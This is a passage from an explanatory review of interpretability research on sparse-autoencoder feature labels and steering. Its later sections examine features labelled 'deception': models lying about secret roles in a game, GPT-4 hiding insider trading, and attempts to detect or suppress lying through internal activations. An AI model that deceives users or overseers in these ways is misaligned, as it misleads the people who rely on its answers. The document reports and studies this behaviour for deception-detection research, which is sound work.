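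Some labels matched their features well. Feature 9463 in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activity also rose steadily across four sets of sentences, from ones about quantum physics to ones about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. Feature 30028 in layer 29, "references to coffee", is the one that responds to "coff". A third feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", followed the word "exposure" itself, and its label described only the word's most common contexts. The feature was also active on a photographer's exposure settings, and steering against it removed the word from a text about cameras.

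When the researchers suppressed the coffin feature, the model switched to "casket". This is better evidence of what the feature does than its activations alone, because the model could still express the idea of a coffin but lost one way of spelling it. A feature for a few letters is also unsurprising at layer 29, which is close to the end of the network, where the model is about to produce its next token.

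The feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself, but it did activate on "cup of poison" and "drank poison". Wine and coffee usually follow "cup of" and "drank", just as the things that move in a pond are usually flies.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether similar features can be told apart by their labels. Five features in layer 18 have labels that mention coffee, or cafés and coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for cafés and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee, and measured all five features on all the terms. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists, while random matching would give one on average. With ten terms per list, this is weak evidence that the features are interchangeable, but it shows that a reader could not safely choose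 between them by label. Three features in different layers also had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently both on the same text and when used for steering.

These examples were hand-picked from one model and one set of SAEs, so they are weak evidence of how often labels fail. The cause of a failure isn't always clear either. Ronge and colleagues point out that the "exposure" feature might combine several human concepts, or its automated label might be poor.

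### When does a part represent a concept?

Ronge and colleagues take their demand for evidence about both inputs and outputs from Freiesleben, for whom a part of a model represents a concept if

- it is active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and
- removing or changing it removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions (functional role).

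Freiesleben argues that individual units in neural networks often fail both conditions because their activity correlates only weakly with the concept and they don't play its role. But the conditions may also allow too many labels. The coffin feature is active on instances of coffee. If suppressing it also keeps the model from writing "coffee", as the feature's response to "coff" suggests, then suppressing it changes the role of that concept too. Read literally, the conditions would allow "coffee" as its label, because they don't require the feature to be inactive on everything else.

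As Chalmers summarises Harding's 2023 account, a representation must carry information about a thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. Chalmers regards the last condition more as a test for theories of meaning than as part of what determines meaning, but it is useful in either role. If the feature means "coffee", its activity on "coffin" is an error, and we would expect later layers to ignore it or go wrong because of it. But the model needed that activity to write "coffin", which was a good word for the sentence. The activity was not an error, so the label "coffee" fails both this test and Reinikainen's.

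Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend Harding's work because it turns the philosophers' criteria into practical advice about experiments. They also warn that researchers often use "feature" to mean both the vehicle, which is the neuron or direction that carries a content, and the content itself, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The disjunction problem arises because researchers can identify a vehicle by its index number and still not know its content.

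### Four things called "deception"

Unlike "coffee", the label "deception" is ambiguous. It could describe a feature that represents any of four things: the topic of deceit, a false statement, a lie told by someone else, or the model's own intention to mislead. The texts below distinguish these meanings.

| What the model reads or writes | Topic of deceit | False statement | Somebody else's lie | Model's own intention to mislead |
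|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reads a dictionary definition of "deceit" | yes | no | no | no |
| It reads a novel in which a butler lies to a detective, who exposes the lie | yes | yes | yes | no |
| It reads a transcript in which a witness gives a false alibi and nobody remarks on it | no | yes | yes | no |
| It gets a date wrong | no | yes | no | no |
| It misleads a user with carefully chosen true statements | no | no | no | yes |

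Most passages that would lead someone to label a feature "deception" are probably like the novel, where the first three contents occur together. More passages like these can't show which of the three the feature responds to, and they provide no evidence about the fourth.

Williams and colleagues use a standard definition of deception as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. Lying usually means telling someone something false that the speaker doesn't believe. A footballer who feints therefore deceives without lying, and jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can involve falsehoods that are not lies.

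Chalmers offers another way to separate the four, by asking what kind of thing a feature represents. Concepts such as *deceit* and *butler* combine into propositions such as *the butler lied to the detective*, which, unlike the concepts, are true or false. An attitude is a system's stance towards a proposition, such as believing it or having it as a goal. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A list of active SAE features is ambiguous in the same way. The features for *butler*, *detective* and *deceit* might all be active whether the butler deceived the detective or the detective deceived the butler.

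The topic of deceit is a concept. Somebody else's lie is a proposition about that person. An intention to mislead is a combination of attitudes, and in the simplest case, a direct lie, a log of the model's states might read:

- Judgement: the shop is closed.
- Goal: the user believes that the shop is open.
- Action: write that the shop is open.

The concept of deceit appears nowhere in this log. Chalmers similarly observes of Anthropic's "sycophancy" feature that a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery, because sycophancy is a way of behaving. A model could likewise deceive someone while a feature for the concept of deceit stayed inactive. The experiments with deception features discussed later have to allow for this.

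Freiesleben's example of a represented concept is addition. A part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer do ordinary sums without it. A part that was active only on essays about arithmetic would fail this standard, because the standard is about doing sums. By the same standard, a part represents deception only if it is active whenever the model deceives someone and removing it stops the model from deceiving people in ways it could before. Passages from a collection of text cannot establish either condition.

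A serious objection to looking for such a part is that language models may not be capable of deception in the usual sense, which requires intentions, or of lying, which requires beliefs and the ability to make assertions. Whether they have any of these is highly controversial. One response is to define deception by its effects, so that a model deceives if its answers predictably mislead people. Williams and colleagues note that this definition no longer mentions the model's internal states, which is a problem for anyone hoping to detect deception from them. Chalmers prefers to loosen the notion of an attitude. Even a thermostat has something like a goal, that the room should be at 70 degrees, and it doesn't need a mind to have one. A state that plays the role of a goal in a model might then be enough for a mechanism claim about deception, and researchers could look for it without first deciding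 whether the model has a mind.

Even if researchers found such a state, they would still have to decide which cases to include. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that hold back information the model has. One conceals from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Standard methods might flag all three as the same "deceptive" mechanism, but developers would want to remove only the first.

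### A neutral name

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. Paine (2009), in a summary with the same title, explains that such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's argument that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". McDermott says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and then try to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

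Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the programmers of 1976 because every dictionary feature starts with a neutral name, its number. If researchers couldn't use the word "deception", they would need evidence about lies the model told to argue that feature 7051 makes it lie. But searching a dictionary of millions of features by number is impractical, so researchers need some kind of label. That label could describe only what they have observed, such as "active on stories about swindlers and double agents".

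Lettvin and colleagues similarly used "net convexity detectors" when they reported their findings, and mentioned "bug perceivers" only on the last page, as a name they had been tempted to use. Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* introduces students to their paper under the heading "Bug Detectors".

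## Does steering show what a feature is?

A label written from passages may describe only what those passages happen to have in common. Steering seems to be a better test, because researchers change the feature themselves and see what the model writes. It can support two separate conclusions, that the feature is real and that its label is right, but it supports them to different degrees. Both conclusions seemed natural when steering led Claude to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

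### Spraying electrons

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known argument for inferring that something exists from the ability to intervene with it. The argument began with a friend's account of an experiment to detect free quarks, according to the London Review of Books' review of Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. A free quark would carry a third of an electron's charge, so the physicists gradually changed the charge on a tiny niobium ball to see whether it passed from negative to positive at zero or at a third of a unit. They changed the charge by spraying the ball with electrons or positrons. Hacking decided that "if you can spray them then they are real".

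The physicists in this experiment used electrons as a tool to study quarks. Hacking thinks that understanding electrons well enough to use them to study something else is stronger evidence that electrons exist than the success of any theory about them. Nobody could have used Vulcan this way, because the planet doesn't exist.

Critics reply that people need a theory to describe what they are manipulating, and the theory may be wrong. Priestley could reliably turn calx into metal, but he thought he was adding phlogiston when he was removing oxygen.

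Steering differs from spraying electrons because the electrons existed before anyone sprayed them, whereas a researcher can add any vector to the activations, including one that the model never produces. The later layers still compute an output from the altered activations, and a large enough push in almost any direction will change that output. Showing that a direction "does something" therefore means little without a comparison with random directions.

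### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Evidence that a label can describe a neuron's inputs better than its effects goes back to at least 2023. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues examined 300 GPT-2 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on 64 per cent of the test texts that fitted its label, and only half of the texts it fired on fitted the label.

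Researchers can also test a neuron's effects by swapping its values between two runs of the model. For example, the model continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher then replaces a neuron's value in this run with its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. This is a gentler intervention than steering at ten times a feature's maximum, because the neuron only takes values it takes on real text.

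The researchers swapped whole groups of neurons, chosen by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to a concept such as verbs or places. On most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random. Choosing the neurons whose activity best tracked the relevant words worked much better. The model did use neurons that responded to these concepts, then, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones. (In no task did changing a single neuron change the model's behaviour.)

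An obvious remedy is to label features by their effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first method directly multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every possible next token. This gives a list of the tokens that the direction favours. The second raises the feature's activation on some random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns the list from either method into a label.

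They compared these labels with ordinary ones on two tests:

- **Input test:** a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the sentences that should activate it.
- **Output test:** the researchers steer with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A language model then picks which of the three sets of outputs matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

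For dictionary features in Gemma 2's residual stream, labels written from activating texts passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, while the two kinds of output-based label passed 54.9 and 56.5 per cent. The labels written from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels that combined all three sources generally did best on both. Neither test is demanding, since they use only neutral sentences and random features for comparison.

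One feature shows why it helps to look at both inputs and outputs. It was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and raising its activation made the model write about war. A labeller who saw only the inputs would call it "business competition", and one who saw only the outputs would call it "war". Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

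Two labels can pass both tests and still describe the same feature quite differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the remaining 46, one label was broader than the other or described a different aspect of the feature.

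Output-based labels are built from lists of tokens, so they work best for features that make particular words more likely. This limits their use for "deception". A feature that makes a model mislead people need not make any particular word more likely, because almost any word can be part of a misleading answer.

### When pushing "primary" produces "school"

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the same feature scores well on both inputs and outputs. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

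For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the feature strongly. They then took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and calculated

(1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is this quantity with steering minus the same quantity without it. If a listed token comes to rank first with a probability of 0.8, having been very unlikely before, the score is about 0.8.

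In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, most features scored close to zero on at least one of the two measures. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both, which may be because they act on later layers in ways that don't show up as particular words. Neither score would detect such effects.

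Feature 9508, in layer 8 of one of these models, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When the researchers greatly increased its activation, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to record which word the model has just read, so the low output score doesn't show that "primary" is the wrong name, although the name would mislead someone who expected the feature to make the model write that word.

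Choosing features by output score made steering work better. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, Arad and colleagues' strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, compared with their own run without filtering. The two- to threefold improvement they report is larger because it is measured against the published results for SAEs, which their unfiltered run had already beaten. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 in the published results for both layers.

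Later work also found that activations are a poor basis for choosing features to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it. A failure to steer is also hard to interpret, because the steering may have been too weak. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a range of strengths on features that had already shown some effect on the output. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7 per cent of these features in layer 20 did not reach the required response at any strength tried, compared with 46 per cent in layer 36.

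### One feature at five strengths

Researchers often check a label by steering at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this is like reading one cell of a table. Their table has a column for each strength and rows for steering with one feature, several features together, and random directions.

Their main example is feature 26221 in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because its most active passages included many statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each question at each steering strength. A strength of 500 means a push 500 times the length of a unit arrow, which is roughly a third of the average activation length at this layer while the model read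 its prompts (about 1,577).

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of words, relative to no steering | Answers without heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Raising the feature made disclaimers rarer, though they should have stayed common if the feature simply produced them. At +500, the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only what the direction does around its usual strength.

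The last two columns show how much of this effect comes from the model breaking down. Standard checks for broken text flag very short answers, long runs of one character, or the same word many times in a row. They flagged nothing at +500. These checks can miss repeated phrases, so the researchers also counted an answer as intact only if the number of different words divided by the total number of words was above 0.6 and no five-word sequence occurred twice. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed. The loss of disclaimers is clear, but a fluent contemplative voice replaced them in only a minority of answers.

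Another common check gave the wrong result. It measures how well the unsteered model predicts the steered text, and researchers treat poorly predicted text as broken. But repetitive text is easier to predict than text with a genuine change of style, so the check favours repetition over the effect the researchers were looking for.

The original label may also have been poor. The researchers gave the four passages with the highest activations to two fresh language models without saying where the passages came from. Both models described the feature as introspective reflection on personal thoughts, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Given that description, a contemplative voice at +500 would be unsurprising. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the label "AI self-disclaimer", but weaker evidence that labels written from passages must miss what a feature does at higher strengths.

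Steering a feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner text. At −200, the variety of words hardly changed, but the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, and the share written mainly as "we" instead of "I" rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent. Since every answer used "we", 61.1 per cent of them contained both the new voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen present the change as one voice replacing another. Given the label, turning the feature down should reduce disclaimers, so the label seems incomplete rather than wrong.

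How often this happens is unknown. The researchers screened 50 features in Qwen with a rule fixed in advance, and it picked out only one. Steering that feature produced repeated words separated by commas. The rule also missed feature 26221. When steering was strong enough to change Qwen's style, the text was usually already repetitive. A larger model might stay coherent over a wider range of steering strengths, but the study covers only three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and one kind of behaviour.

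### Three features at once

The same study found an effect that tests of single features would have missed. The researchers tested feature 26221 and two others in Qwen, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Subtracting 500 units of any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers subtracted 500 units of all three, some answers still had the layout of a recipe but were filled with meaningless codes, such as a difficulty level of "Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

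Three pushes together are larger than one, however, so the damage might come from size alone. The cosine similarities between the three directions are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, which makes the length of their sum

√(3 + 2 × (−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) ≈ 1.91

Subtracting 500 units of each is therefore a single push of about 956. The fair comparison is with a push of about 1,000 in another direction, and the researchers confirmed that such pushes changed the length and angle of the activations by similar amounts. They then counted answers that contained the codes:

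| What the researchers subtracted | Answers with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| All three features, 500 units each | 7 of 72 |
| The "philosophy of mind" feature, 1,000 units | 1 of 90 |
| One of 50 random directions, 1,000 units | 6 of 2,400 |
| One of five other sets of three features, 500 units each | 0 of 360 |

Size alone doesn't explain the codes. The six cases from random directions overstate the rate, since three of them were ordinary English, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The comparison with a single feature is less certain because the margins of error overlap slightly.

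Steering with the random directions also did damage. It reduced the variety of words to 0.65 of its normal level, and the standard detector flagged 8.5 per cent of the answers as broken, compared with 4.2 per cent for the three features. The control shows only that this *kind* of damage depends on which directions are used.

The experiment does not establish Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conclusion that the three features are jointly necessary for filling a text with sensible content. They chose the features for being much more active on introspective answers than on recipes, so there was probably little of them to remove when the model wrote about soup. An SAE feature's strength cannot fall below zero, but subtracting 500 units of its direction can push the activations far past that point, to values they would not normally reach. The result shows that the model cannot write recipes well with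 such activations, but not whether it normally needs these features to write them.

Random directions also did less damage than feature directions in the other two models. In Gemma, raising three features together broke 58.3 per cent of answers to unrelated tasks, compared with 1.7 per cent for random pushes of the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B, lowering three features broke 20.8 per cent, while random pushes broke none. But pushing a single feature equally hard broke 12.5 per cent. With samples of 24, that difference is too small to show that combining features added to the damage.

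### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Another approach avoids pushing the model altogether. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work out a feature's likely role from the weights of the SAE and the model. They start from the feature's encoder weights e and its direction w. The model has one list of numbers for each token it can read and another for each token it can write. Leaving out a rescaling step, this gives two scores for every token t:

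- e · read(t), which is high if reading t should activate the feature
- w · write(t), which is high if the feature should make the model write t

They also multiply w by the weights of the next layer's attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information from one token's position to another. Some features influence which earlier tokens a head draws on. An English label would probably never describe this influence, because such a feature need not correspond to any recognisable group of words.

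For about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models, the tokens with the highest writing scores formed a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". That share ranged from roughly 10 to 50 per cent, depending on how strict a cutoff the researchers used. The remaining features may still have a meaning, because a feature for an abstract topic might not give high scores to any small group of words.

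To check their predictions, Liu and Deng removed features that were active on real text by setting their strength to zero. For comparison, they removed another feature from the same layer that was active at the same token, had a direction of nearly the same length, and favoured no coherent group of words. Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect on the score of its top token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. This test is easy to pass, since the comparison feature had no particular connection with that token. But removing the coherent features also changed the model's overall predictions much more.

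A feature's weights can give a wrong idea of what it does, and steering can correct that mistake. Gemma 2 uses the same list of numbers to read a token as to write it, so a feature that records the word "primary" can look like one that makes the model write it. Strengthening that feature, number 9508, produces "school" instead. Llama 3.1 has separate lists, and Liu and Deng found that its early features mostly match the lists for reading tokens, while its late features match the lists for writing them. This agrees with what Arad and colleagues found by steering Gemma.

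### From an effect to a mechanism

An output claim is true of a particular model, set of prompts and steering strength, and researchers should state all three. For example, adding 500 units of feature 26221 reduced disclaimers in Qwen3-1.7B's answers about itself from 87.5 to 34.4 per cent. "Feature 26221 controls disclaimers" is easier to remember, but it would lead people to expect raising the feature to add disclaimers.

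Even if steering with a feature worked perfectly at every strength, it would not establish a mechanism claim, because the behaviour could have a different cause when the model isn't steered. Alcohol makes people slur their speech, and more alcohol makes it worse, but someone who is slurring may have had a stroke. To support a mechanism claim, researchers have to find the feature active when the behaviour occurs without steering, and show that removing only that activity makes the behaviour less likely. Liu and Deng's removals provide this kind of evidence, but only for the next token on passages where each feature is most active.

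A feature may have contributed to a behavior even if removing it changes nothing, because other parts of the model may compensate. Zero activity is easier to interpret. Suppose raising entry 7051, the imaginary "deception" feature, reliably makes a model lie, but the entry stays at zero whenever the model lies without intervention. Then entry 7051 did not cause those lies, even though its direction can cause lying.

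## What happened when features labelled "deception" were put to use?

Entry 7051 is imaginary, but researchers have steered real features with labels like "Acts of deception and dishonesty". Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, turned such features down, and a model began to claim that it was conscious. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, turned them down while a model was lying in a game, but it kept lying. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, made a model reveal every secret key it had been withholding. The three teams meant different things by "deception", and Berg's and DeLeeuw's teams probably steered at least one of the same features.

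### Claims of consciousness

Berg and colleagues first prompted models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what they were experiencing, if anything. Seven commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families described some experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials. Six of the seven almost never did so after control prompts, such as a request to write a history of the Roman Empire.

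To test whether these claims were sincere or a kind of roleplay, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with dictionary features from a tool made by Goodfire. The features had labels about deception and roleplay. After the same opening prompt, the researchers asked the model whether it was conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they picked two to four of the features at random and set them all low (between −0.6 and −0.4 on the tool's scale) or all high (between 0.4 and 0.6). The model claimed to be conscious in 96 per cent of 50 trials with the features low, and in 16 per cent of 50 trials with them high. Steering six features one at a time produced the same pattern.

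A gap of 48 trials to 8 is much too large to be luck. The researchers reasoned that if the claims were roleplay, raising these features should have produced more of them. Since it produced fewer, they suggested that the model may be roleplaying when it *denies* being conscious. The argument has four steps:

1. The features control how far the model deceives people or plays a role.
2. Turning them down therefore makes the model's answers more sincere.
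3. With the features turned down, the model says it is conscious, and with them turned up, it says it is not.
4. So the claims are the sincere answers, and the denials may be a performance.

Only step 3 is an observation. Step 1 is an output claim that comes from the labels. If the researchers had known the features only by their index numbers, they would have found that lowering certain features makes Llama say yes to a question about consciousness and raising them makes it say no, but they could not have concluded anything about sincerity from this.

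The observation could just as well count against the labels. One of the six features is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", which suggests that turning it up would make a model hide that it is a machine. But with features from this group turned up, Llama wrote things like "I am a machine processing language, not experiencing". Berg and colleagues kept the labels and changed their view of the denials. They could also have kept the ordinary view, that the model repeats what its developers trained it to write, and concluded that the labels are wrong about what the features do. Similarly, raising the Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" made disclaimers rarer.

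The wording of Llama's answers suggests a more mundane explanation, that the features may promote talk of pretence on any subject. With the features turned up, Llama also wrote "My words are a fabrication of awareness" and that it was "simply simulating responses". The easiest way to bring pretence into an answer about consciousness is to call the consciousness fake, and the language model that sorted the answers would count that as a denial. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by turning up the same features and asking about a painting or a banknote. If Llama started calling these forgeries, its denials of consciousness would need no special explanation.

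### The same label in a game of lying

If step 1 is right, turning the features down should also make Llama lie less about other things. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a similar test. They adapted a party game in which players have secret loyalties and gave each model an invented transcript of the first rounds. The model secretly leads one side, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win if it lies. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

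In a version of the game with snails and slugs, Llama 3.3 70B said "I am a Snail" although it was the Slugmaster. The researchers searched Goodfire's tool for features with labels related to deception, found more than 100, and tried to stop the lie by steering with them. The model still lied even when they turned the features down as far as the tool allowed. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool was working.

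One of the features had the label "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Berg and colleagues steered a feature with the same label, in the same model, with the same company's tool. The two teams therefore almost certainly used the same dictionary, and probably the same entry. (Berg and colleagues identify their features by label and not by index number, so the match isn't certain. Ronge and colleagues found three different features with the label "references to coffee", though those were in different layers.)

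If it is the same entry, then lowering it to −0.6 made Llama claim to be conscious, but lowering it to −1 did not stop the model from telling a plain lie. In that case, lowering the feature can't be changing answers about consciousness by switching off lying in general. A defender of step 1 might reply that lies in a game don't count, because the rules invite them, and that the feature controls only insincere talk about the model itself. But then the feature's label is badly wrong, because a lie told to win a game is a clear case of tactical deception.

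The evidence from the game is thin, however. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and call their findings preliminary. A setting of −1 is also outside the −0.6 to 0.6 range in which Berg and colleagues say Goodfire's features are most stable. Steering with identity-related features often made the model repeat itself incoherently.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also looked at which features were active during lies, using a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples. The only reliably active one was labelled "secrecy in interactions", which is unsurprising in a game about secret roles. Some of the examples came from an earlier study in which GPT-4 traded on inside information and hid it, so Gemma was only processing text about another model's deception. For those examples,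 the inactivity is evidence against the input claim as well as the mechanism claim.

Despite these failures, some features may make a model more honest. Templeton and colleagues found that raising either the feature for internal conflicts or one for openness and honesty stopped Claude from pretending to have forgotten a word. Each result is a single demonstration, and neither feature has "deception" in its label.

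### Trading or refusing

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored labels and compared patterns of activity across a whole dictionary of features. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to trade on inside information, and sorted its responses into trades, trades found but not made, and refusals. Plots of the feature activations showed separate clusters for trades and refusals. The researchers take this as a sign that unlabelled features could help assess risk even where labelled ones fail.

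But the clusters separate trading from refusing, and a model can make an illegal trade without deceiving anyone. The features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". A response that places an order contains quantities and a refusal mostly doesn't, so the clusters may reflect little more than what the responses look like. Features from a much smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, also separated the groups. The smaller model was probably given the larger one's responses, in which case its features can't have influenced the decision to trade.

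### Do the features track honesty?

To address the objection that their labels might be wrong, Berg and colleagues steered with the same features while Llama answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. It did better with them turned down in 28 of the 29 categories the researchers could compare. They suggest the features may belong to a general "honesty axis".

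This is the best evidence for step 1 because it has nothing to do with consciousness. It shows that the features affect how often the model's answers are true, but a false answer isn't always a dishonest one. The language model that graded the answers had only two options, "truthful" and "deceptive", so it had to count every mistake as deception. To show that the features affect honesty, the researchers would need to use questions that Llama answers correctly without steering, and show that its activations still contain the right answer when it gives a wrong one under steering.

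Their comparison is also between low and high settings, so it doesn't show how either compares with no steering. Steering often makes a model's answers worse in general, so turning the features up could have lowered Llama's score without changing its honesty.

A comparison with random features would help to rule this out, but Berg and colleagues didn't run one for either TruthfulQA or the question about consciousness. Their controls used the same features with different prompts. Comparing against random features can greatly affect the conclusion. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports that removing 200 chosen features had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of removing random ones. It contrasts this with earlier work on larger sets of features, in which the effect disappeared when compared with a random control.

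Another missing control is a set of absurd questions. Steering might make a model more likely to answer yes to any yes-or-no question, including "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this by adding concepts to Claude's activations and asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The added concepts did not produce more yes answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found much the same with other models, but yes answers were far more common when the questions were closer in subject to the real one, even though the answer was still plainly no. Asking Llama a question like "Are you made of wood in this moment?" after the same opening prompt would have been a useful check.

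### Did steering just weaken the model's training?

Developers commonly train chat models to deny being conscious. Turning the features down might therefore have weakened the effect of that training without making the model more sincere. Berg and colleagues offer two main replies.

Their first reply is that steering had no such effect after the control prompts. When Llama had been writing about Rome, or had received no opening prompt, it made no claims of experience in 20 trials, whether the features were turned up or down. If turning the features down simply removed the trained denials, the denials should have disappeared in these trials too.

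This reply is reasonable, but it damages the researchers' own argument. As evidence that denials are roleplay, they cite the nearly identical disclaimers that models give after the control prompts. Yet turning down "deception" after those prompts did not change Llama's denials, so by their own test these denials are sincere. The researchers could say that the model has experiences only while it focuses on itself, and that its denials at other times are therefore true, but then the similarity of the disclaimers is not evidence of roleplay.

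There may also be a simpler reason why steering worked only after the self-focusing prompt. *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open models, attributes steering's effect on yes-or-no answers to how confident a model already was. After writing about Rome, Llama may have given its denial too high a probability for steering to change the answer.

The second reply is that steering didn't unlock other things that developers train models to avoid. Berg and colleagues tried the features on prompts for harmful or contentious content, with 20 trials for each kind, and had a language model rate the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5:

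| Kind of content | Features turned up | Features turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| Political | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Self-harm | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Sexual | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Violent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Turning the features down didn't undo all of the model's safety training, since the ratings stayed at or near the minimum. (The researchers also say the features had no systematic effect, which is harder to reconcile with the results on the toxic prompts.) But denying consciousness and refusing to write violent stories are different behaviours, and steering could weaken one without affecting the other.

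Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, suggest that the features may track compliance with later training instead of untruthfulness. If so, turning them down might change what the model believes about itself rather than reveal a belief it had been hiding. Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers on models' activations to tell true answers from false ones, and found no clear evidence that models were being untruthful when they denied being sentient. Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.23 on questions about its own sentience, and their most reliable classifier gave 0.21. But they didn't use the self-focusing prompt, so their result agrees with what Berg and colleagues found after the control prompts, and both studies could be right.

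*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) shows that claims of consciousness can increase without an intervention on a "deception" feature. The researchers removed the direction that three small models use for refusing harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' average rating of their own consciousness rose from 2.31 to 4.61. But they also attributed more of a mind to technology (from 1.88 to 3.66) and to natural things other than animals (from 2.26 to 4.33). It would be odd to conclude that the models had been hiding the truth about whether these natural things have minds. This intervention also made the models answer harmful requests, which Berg's did not, so the two interventions probably work differently.

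### Sincere but untrue

Even if the features control pretence exactly as described, a model's claim to be conscious could be free of pretence and still be false. Models learn to write from human authors, who describe themselves as conscious, and a model might do the same without representing it as an act. Berg and colleagues list this possibility among their limitations. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, thinks it is what happens.

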